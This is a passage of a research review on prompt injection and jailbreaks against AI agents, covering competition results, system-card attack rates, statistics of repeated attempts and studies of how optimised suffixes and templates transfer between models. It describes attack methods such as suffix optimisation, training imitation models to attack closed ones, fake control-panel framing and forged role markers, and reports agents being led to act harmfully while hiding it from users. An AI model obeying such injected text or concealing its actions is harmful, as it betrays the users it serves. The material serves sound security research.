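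Such training also does not address attacks that contain no instructions, like the notice that gave a false account for paying the rent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools even when the agent follows no outside instructions.

The practical reply to these arguments is to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C recommends ordinary software checks on an agent's actions, and cites a rule from a discussion involving Willison that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier is allowed to do, so it couldn't pay the supplier. It could still extract the amount and account number for a separate program to check against the approved list.

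Such limits reduce the harm even if the model acts on everything it reads, but they don't improve its judgement. If the payment program allows bills up to €5,000 from approved suppliers, a dishonest supplier can still send a false bill for €4,900. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

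## How often do injected instructions succeed against current agents?

Injected instructions rarely succeed against the most resistant current agents when the attacker reuses old attacks, but they can succeed more than half the time when the attacker has practised on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, followed injected instructions from old attacks in about one attempt in a thousand. In another test of the same product, an automated attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, although an older model answered most of the requests.

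### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Much of the evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, and from later tests that reuse attacks from such contests. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, hosted the competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

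The agent used tools such as an inbox in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The harmful action always resembled the job the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Assistants routinely mark emails as read, so this is harder to recognise as an attack than a sudden transfer of money.

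Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, the link between capability and resistance to attacks was weak and not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gemini.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-using agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. A model can also be much more vulnerable in one setting than it is on average. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer, almost twice its overall rate.

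Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate during the competition, so the contestants didn't run out of attacks that worked. But they chose their own targets, and a small number of skilled people contributed a large share of the attacks, so their success rates don't measure the chance that a typical malicious email works.

### Hiding the attack from the user

Most users see only an agent's final message, because few read the log of its tool calls. The competition therefore required contestants to trigger the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in that message.

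A program checked the agent's tool calls against the target action. A language model then scored the final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack passed only if every score exceeded 7. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the program and two only the language model.

The concealment rule lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the rule in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's message met the rule in only 24% of such cases, so it took the harmful action roughly four times as often as its 0.5% success rate. An attack that the employee notices afterwards may still be good enough for a dishonest supplier, because the money could be gone by then.

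The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, but dividing by submissions would have given an overall rate of 12.8%.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Contestants could use both direct and indirect injection.

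Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model, which had few failures against direct attacks and more when the attack came through tools or outside content.

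The success rates of 27.1% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure counts successes per session, and a session could include several messages. The raw totals from 2025 give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, with direct and indirect attacks combined. The 2025 contestants also didn't have to hide their attacks from the user.

The number of scenarios in which every attack failed is a more informative comparison. In 2025, contestants eventually made every model break its rules on every target behaviour. In 2026, every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Part of this difference may be due to the number of attempts, which was about 12,000 for Opus 4.5 and about 80,000 for the average model in 2025.

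Replaying the same old attacks on every model removes differences in attackers' effort. After the 2025 competition, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per target behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules on close to 100%.

### Results for models released in September 2026

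Gray Swan now maintains a similar benchmark of indirect attacks from its 2026 competitions, and developers report the results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. Disclosure has improved during the year. VentureBeat compared three developers earlier and found that only one had published success rates for repeated attempts, or results both with and without safeguards.

The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within the given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

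| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. This is a large improvement on the 2025 replays, in which ten attacks were enough to break most models almost everywhere. But the benchmarks contain different attacks, and the 2025 set included direct ones.

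Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Only five of its 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack, so one or two more could have noticeably changed the computer-use figure.

The Claude and GPT figures are closer to comparable than most because both companies used attacks from the first and second quarters of 2026. But Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, and the protections differed. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic turned off its protections against prompt injection but left on its filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, which can pass a request to an older model. Six extra attacks probably don't explain the gap between 1.0% and 8.5%, but the different protections mean it isn't a clean comparison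 of the models themselves.

New models also have an advantage on a benchmark made of old attacks. Contestants in an attack competition often tailor their attacks to a particular model, so models used in the competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves these models out of its comparison. A model released later is tested on attacks written for other models, while a real attacker can write new ones for it.

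Measured success rates depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own automated tests, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra, which OpenAI trained against an automated attacker. In a separate test, the agent had access to a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure isn't an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use.

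These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic announced the next version of Fable in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newer models, and describes itself as the only known benchmark to achieve any. This is evidence that the model can be compromised, though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

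### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The earlier formula for repeated attempts can exaggerate the danger when scenarios differ in difficulty. In 2025, Anthropic reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. For at least one success in 100 attempts, the formula gives

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The reported figure was 63%. If each scenario i has its own chance of success, pᵢ, the average over n scenarios after k attempts is

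ASR at k = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63%, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all the vulnerable scenarios and in none of the others, so the average would be 63%. Real scenarios surely vary more gradually, but the example shows that differences in difficulty are enough to explain the gap.

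Anthropic's later results include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which allows a direct check of the simple formula. The table compares those numbers with the formula's predictions. All the models had reasoning turned on and no protection against prompt injection.

| Test | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Predicted share of scenarios broken | Actual share |
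|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% (10 of 110) |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% (7 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | Almost 100% | 68% (27 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% (31 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% (2 of 14) |

The formula overestimates the number of broken scenarios in the first four rows. The last row has only two successes, each in a different scenario, which is too little evidence to tell whether some scenarios were easier than others.

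In the browsing test, attackers succeeded in 29 of the 100 attempts on the ten vulnerable scenarios and in none of the 1,000 attempts on the other hundred. The average success rate was 2.64%, but a firm that uses its agent in a situation like one of the ten faces a much higher risk, and it can't tell from the average whether it is in that group.

Attackers can also send the same attack to many people. Anthropic points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would compromise one agent on average. But the copies all contain the same words, and many of the agents will run on the same model, so the attempts are far from independent. The actual number compromised could range from none to hundreds, depending on how effective the email is.

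### When the attacker gets better

The same models fail much more often against a stronger attacker. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that searches for attacks and learns from what works. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on a wider range of attacks.

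The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models had reasoning turned on. The last column adds probes, which inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
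| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts by the older attacker but 9% by the stronger one, with the same scenarios and the same number of attempts. It did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much worse against the stronger one, so a buyer's choice between the two models could depend on which test they used.

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate on a single attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. Over many attempts, however, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes.

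Two differences probably explain most of the gap between the stronger attacker's 57% and Fable 5.1's 0.3% on the coding part of the fixed benchmark. The fixed benchmark replays old attacks, whereas Shade generates new ones, and Shade had also trained on the scenarios used in the test. The older model also answered more of the requests in the Shade test, about 64% compared with roughly half, but that difference is too small to explain much of the gap.

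Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact setup and risk being detected each time they try. The 57% result is therefore not a reliable forecast of what will happen to users. But the test shows that successful attacks exist in nearly all of these scenarios, and a patient attacker with a similar copy of the system might find them.

Automated attackers can also outperform people on the same target. OpenAI ran its own attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the Arena. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios. A low success rate in a human competition may therefore partly reflect the contestants' limits.

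Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Edelman and colleagues' forged user messages worked far more often for ordinary office tasks than for openly malicious ones, so a benchmark of obviously harmful actions can produce a low success rate even if the model often mistakes the attacker's messages for the user's.

### Which model was answering?

Some answers in the tests of Fable 5.1 could have come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter can send it requests flagged as potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's external tests now have to run with these filters on, so the results match what users get but are weaker evidence about Fable itself.

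On the fixed benchmark, this made little difference. Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests, and attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those runs and 0.07% of the runs that Fable answered. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were on these requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. The attacker must therefore have succeeded on almost nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

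The filter diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks away from Fable 5.1, and those may also have contained the most effective injections. The results therefore don't show that Fable is immune to these attacks. To measure Fable's own resistance, Anthropic would have to give it the diverted requests.

The combined figure matters more to users. An attacker who can trigger the filter may be able to choose the weaker model, in which case a safety measure makes the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

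Gray Swan found that earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models reason, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures in its September system card, but readers who compare them with those in older cards could mistake the correction for a change in the models.

### Tests that no attack passed

A result of zero successful attacks can also mislead. With all its browser protections on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the older Fable 5 failed once under the same conditions.

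If a test contains n independent attempts and none succeeds, the largest true success rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n.

For 1,100 attempts, that is about 0.3%. But the concentration of successes in a few scenarios shows that ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If we count only the 110 scenarios, up to about 3% of similar scenarios could still have weaknesses.

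People who attack a real assistant usually know much less about it than the Arena's contestants did. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant reveal a file of secrets by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the agent program from the deleted-inbox incident. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

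The attackers got almost no feedback to improve their attempts because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails. Its instructions also explicitly forbade revealing that file. The volume of attacks made the assistant suspicious, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that this was probably a coordinated security test. When it read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval began processing each email separately. Google also suspended the assistant's email account for three days because of the unusual activity.

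The experiment is good evidence that casual attackers would struggle to get that secret. But it tested only one goal, and even the Arena's better-informed contestants failed to break Opus 4.5 in most scenarios. A different goal, such as getting the assistant to file a message in the wrong place, might have been easier to achieve and could have gone unnoticed.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes two tests of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode replaces requests for the user's approval with automatic safety checks. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

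Both results can be correct. By the same calculation, an agent with zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios could still be vulnerable in up to about 4% of similar ones, and that limit applies only to attacks like those the firm tried. Rehberger arranged files so that an ordinary step in the agent's work would run his code. A test built around malicious instructions could easily miss this attack because it never told the model to do anything harmful.

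## Do attacks found on one model work on another?

Attacks found on a model that resists them well often work on less resistant models, but attacks found on a weak model usually fail on a strong one. Nearly all the evidence concerns jailbreaks and planted instructions. Much less of it covers whether an attacker could exploit the same tokenizer flaw, or the same loss of a rule from limited context, in another model.

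Suppose the dishonest supplier has found a line of text that makes his own copy of a model approve a false invoice. The line may not work a second time even on that copy, because a model's output varies from run to run. It may also fail at the firm, which may use a different model or update its model before the invoice arrives. The firm's agent may also have other tools and a differently worded request, which changes the task. Strictly, transfer means success on a different model, but published transfer rates often also reflect chance, a new task or a new version of the model.

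### Repeating an attack on the same model

After the Arena competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on every compatible model, including the one it had originally succeeded against. Many attacks failed when repeated on their original model. Those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked on them again at least half the time, about as often as repeated attacks worked on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

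We should expect some attacks to fail on a rerun when a collection contains only successes. Suppose contestants make 1,000 attempts, 20 with a strong attack that works 80% of the time and 980 with weak attacks that work 1% of the time. About 16 strong and 10 weak attempts succeed, and all 26 enter the collection. On a rerun, about 13 of the strong attacks and almost none of the weak ones succeed, so about 50% of the collection works again.

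An attack's success rate on a new model should therefore be compared with its rate on the original model, not with 100%. An attack that works half the time on both has transferred with no loss of effectiveness.

Sampling several answers can reduce the role of chance. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each jailbreak from each model and had a judge model score them from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. The two can differ greatly, since a jailbreak that gets a harmful answer one time in five would get at least one harmful answer in ten tries about 89% of the time.

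### Optimised suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) started much of the concern about transfer with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a program to find short, mostly meaningless strings, called suffixes, that make a model comply when a user adds them to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes also worked on commercial models that the program had never used in its search.

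The program doesn't search for a particular harmful answer. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply. The agreement has to restate the request. Otherwise the program could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless. For a request r and suffix s, the program tries to reduce

L(r, s) = −log P(agreeing opening | r followed by s).

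The method uses the model's weights to estimate which single-token changes would lower the loss L, tests a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. To find a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues minimised the sum of L over 25 requests and several open-weight models. The attacker needs white-box access to those models, but only ordinary chat access to the final target.

They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. Vicuna and Guanaco are the open-weight models used in the search.

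| Target | Request alone | Suffix found on Vicuna | Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column contains the best-known results, but there the attacker could try up to four suffixes per request. The PaLM 2 test also favored the attacker, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight answers complied. Even so, a single suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4, whose weights the researchers didn't have.

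Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although L kept improving on the open-weight models. The program had apparently begun to exploit peculiarities of the open-weight models that the commercial ones didn't share.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the method on 13 open-weight models. They measured the rise in harmful answers that the suffix caused,

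ΔASR = max(0, ASR with suffix − ASR without),

and averaged it over three suffixes for each set of source models. Suffixes from the sets that Zou and colleagues had used worked on some models, but the average rise was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B.

The models that resisted best had gone through preference optimisation, in which developers train a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Models that had only learned to copy examples of good answers were much easier to attack, even when they refused ordinary harmful requests. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Often they had little effect even on the model they were optimised on. For example, when Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 13B, harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average.

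The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues also found that attacks transferred to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. They used more varied requests and a stricter grader, and they averaged results over suffixes, while Zou and colleagues reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes. The higher figures are relevant to an attacker who can try several suffixes and use the best one, but they don't show that a given suffix will work on a given model.

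### Why text attacks can transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why attacks written as text can move between models that work differently inside. In their simplest case, a model turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose a second model has internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input. Any change to the text therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

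An attack that instead adds δ to the internal numbers changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first model typically has only about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second, which is about 1% when H = 4,096.

Their experiments fit this account. Attacks that altered language models' internal numbers in ways no typed text could reproduce rarely worked on other models, while text suffixes worked more often. The researchers optimised each suffix on two models that handle both images and text, then tried it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. The proof shows why text attacks can transfer, but it can't be used to predict which ones will, because real models don't compute identical functions.

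In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict success. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or older open-weight models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. They also calculated each model's refusal direction, v, which is its average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

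If a is the model's activity on a request alone and a′ its activity with the suffix, the suffix's "push" away from refusal is

a · v − a′ · v.

Push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On Vicuna, the request's own alignment with the refusal direction mattered more. With the other features at their average, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5 3B and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered little. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

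Ball and colleagues tested whether push causes success by changing the suffix search to favour push. With the best of six settings, the share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports their explanation, but the improvement is small, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results probably exaggerates it. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, which is the harder model to break.

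### Similar models and imitations

Angell and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open-weight models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 techniques with 313 harmful requests. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 prompts that each model represented as closest to each one. If G and G′ are the two resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the models' similarity is

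|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

which is the share of pairs found by either model that both models found.

For each pair of models, they checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor among very similar models. Its quality varied among dissimilar models, some of which still shared many weaknesses. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This measure shows whether the same jailbreaks tend to be the effective ones on both models, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular jailbreak will transfer.

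A correlation between models' similarity and how well attacks transfer could arise because similar models had similar safety training. So Angell and colleagues made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, but not its answers to harmful ones. Jailbreaks, including new ones optimised on the imitator, then transferred better from the imitator to the original. The experiment covered three pairs of models from different families and is good evidence that similarity itself helps attacks transfer.

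The result matters for closed models because an attacker with ordinary chat access could collect harmless answers, train an imitation on them, search for attacks with full access to the imitation's weights, and return to the real service only at the end. Zou and colleagues had suspected something similar, since Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and suffixes found using Vicuna worked better on the GPT models than on Claude. But the imitation experiments involved open-weight chat models, so they don't show how much an imitation would help against a current commercial agent with tools and filters.

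### The Arena reruns

The Arena reruns are the most direct evidence about agents. Each row of the table shows how a group of attacks performed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Above 10% |
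| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, in some cases perhaps more reliably than on Opus. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were useful against other weak models but not against Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks on the more resistant models also transferred best in the 2025 competition.

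Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit fundamental flaws that many models share, while attacks on weak models use simpler tricks. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, is more cautious and says that attacks that work across many models and scenarios "potentially" exploit shared weaknesses.

The pattern could arise even if the models share no flaw in how they work. For example, each attack could have one strength and each model one resistance, with an attack working whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that works on the most resistant model would then work on all the others, whatever makes each of them vulnerable. Combined with the unreliability of single reruns, this would produce results much like those in the table.

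But strength alone can't fully explain why attacks transfer between models. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. This suggests that related models share weaknesses, perhaps because of similar training. It is weaker evidence for a flaw common to all language models.

The Opus sample is also small. If 19 of 44 attacks succeed, or about 43%, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 58%. Even this range assumes the attacks are independent, which they aren't, because contestants often reused their own ideas.

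The scenarios also differed. In the final competition results, contestants beat Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the attacks that beat it come mostly from scenarios that were hard even for the most resistant model. Other models might have failed in those scenarios against almost any decent attack, which could explain part of the 44–81%. A fairer comparison would use only attacks from those scenarios, whichever model they had beaten.

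The choice of scenarios can't explain why essentially all of Qwen's attacks failed on Opus. There were 276 of these attacks, with at most nine per scenario, so they must cover at least 31 of the 41 scenarios, including some where Opus was vulnerable to other attacks. The difference between strong and weak attacks therefore seems real, even if the exact transfer rates depend on the scenarios.

Contestants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another. They couldn't see the models' names, but they could see whether an attack had worked. An attack listed under Opus may have started as a successful attack on three weaker models. If so, its later success on those models would show that the contestant had already found a widely effective attack, not that searching on Opus had uncovered a deeper flaw.

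### One template in 21 scenarios

An attacker who can change a few words doesn't need the same text to work everywhere. Dziemian and colleagues looked for templates by embedding each successful attack and linking those with very similar embeddings. They kept groups that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group contained 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. All presented the agent's work as a simulation with a control panel, so that the attacker's text seemed to have special authority. The group with the next widest range contained 11 attacks across eight scenarios and five models. These attacks imitated formal documents replacing the agent's usual rules.

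These numbers show the range of models and scenarios where the template worked, but they don't show its success rate because the groups contain only successful attacks. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, and 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. One contestant contributed all 63 attacks, so the range partly reflects that person's persistence. The result still matters for security, because one person with one template got past nine models.

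The 2025 competition provides success rates for another template, in which the attacker fills in only the harmful task. A single message built from it broke the rules on 58% of target behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% for both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These are older models, but the result shows one template can work on many tasks with almost no extra effort. Such templates are the exception, since the competition paper describes most attacks as closely tailored to one model and behaviour.

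Some kinds of attack also seem to transfer slightly better than others. In the Arena reruns, attacks that used fake formatting, invented messages or a ready-made tool call succeeded about 30% of the time. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning had the highest success rate during the competition but succeeded only 27% of the time in the reruns. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because models use different formats for their reasoning. The gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially since most of the attacks were found on less resistant models.

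### When the model is updated

Old attacks can work much less often on a developer's newer model. Of the Arena's rerun attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this can't explain the whole difference, since even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on at least 36% of the remaining attacks. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these attacks much better, though contestants who could practise on it might find new attacks that work.

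A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. The attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 35% of the time with reasoning turned off and 30% with it turned on. A firm that turns off reasoning to save money could make its agent somewhat easier to hijack.

Attacks from the 2025 benchmark also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in that competition. Old attacks may therefore succeed against a new model if its developer hasn't improved its resistance.

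Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections. The result may reflect better training, but a new model also has an advantage if the attacks were written for older ones.

The Arena reruns put the models from the competition at a disadvantage, because each one again faced the attacks that had already beaten it. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the full set, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those must have come from the 44 that had beaten it before. Without those 44, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7%.

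The mix of attacks also affects the averages. Attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and two of Amazon's Nova models made up 45% of the set, while those found on Opus made up less than 2%. Attacks found on weaker models rarely work on strong ones, so a resistant model gets a better average than it would if the set included the same number of attacks from every model.

Selection also raises the overall attack success rates, because every attack in the set had already succeeded at least once. This is why even Opus did worse in the reruns than in the competition. The 2025 benchmark was even more selective, because its researchers had a stricter judge check the successful attacks, then chose up to five for each model and behaviour. Both benchmarks show what an attacker could do with attacks that had already worked somewhere, not how likely an ordinary hostile email is to work on a second model.

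### Would other weaknesses transfer?

Tokenizer faults should transfer mainly between models that share a vocabulary, because a string can be a glitch token only if the model's vocabulary has a token for it. That is why Land and Bartolo could use Llama 2's misread strings to investigate a closed Mistral model. But models with the same vocabulary can still misread different strings if they were trained differently, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do.

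The same limit applies to attacks that split a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way. The attacker sends token numbers, which usually stand for different text in another model's vocabulary. Optimised suffixes are less restricted because the attacker sends them as text. Zou and colleagues found that these suffixes worked even on models that divide the text into completely different tokens, so a shared tokenizer can't be the main reason they transfer.

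Forged role markers are somewhere in between. An exact copy of one model's marker can become a reserved token on another model only if that model reserves the same string. A looser imitation relies on how models interpret text rather than on one tokenizer's settings, so it may work more widely, as Edelman and colleagues' results on several closed models suggest.

Only Chen reports transfer figures for attacks that make a summary omit a rule. Instructions tuned on either DeepSeek or GLM worked on the other at least 75% of the time, but on Claude only 10–20% of the time. This resembles the Arena pattern, but the baselines change how the figures should be interpreted.

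| Text aimed at the summariser | DeepSeek | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document with no instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Instruction posing as a system message | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Instruction that appeals to the length limit | 95% | 60% | 65% |

DeepSeek broke the rule 85% of the time even when the document contained no instruction, so a rate of 75% or more on DeepSeek is poor evidence that an instruction tuned on GLM had any effect there. The evidence for transfer from DeepSeek to GLM is better, since the fake system message that worked best on DeepSeek also raised GLM's violation rate from 40% to 85%.

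On Claude, the fake system message did worse than no instruction. The appeal to the length limit, the most effective wording on Claude, also worked on the other two models. That fits the idea that attacks that work on resistant models are the most likely to work on others, but the test covered only three models and five tasks.

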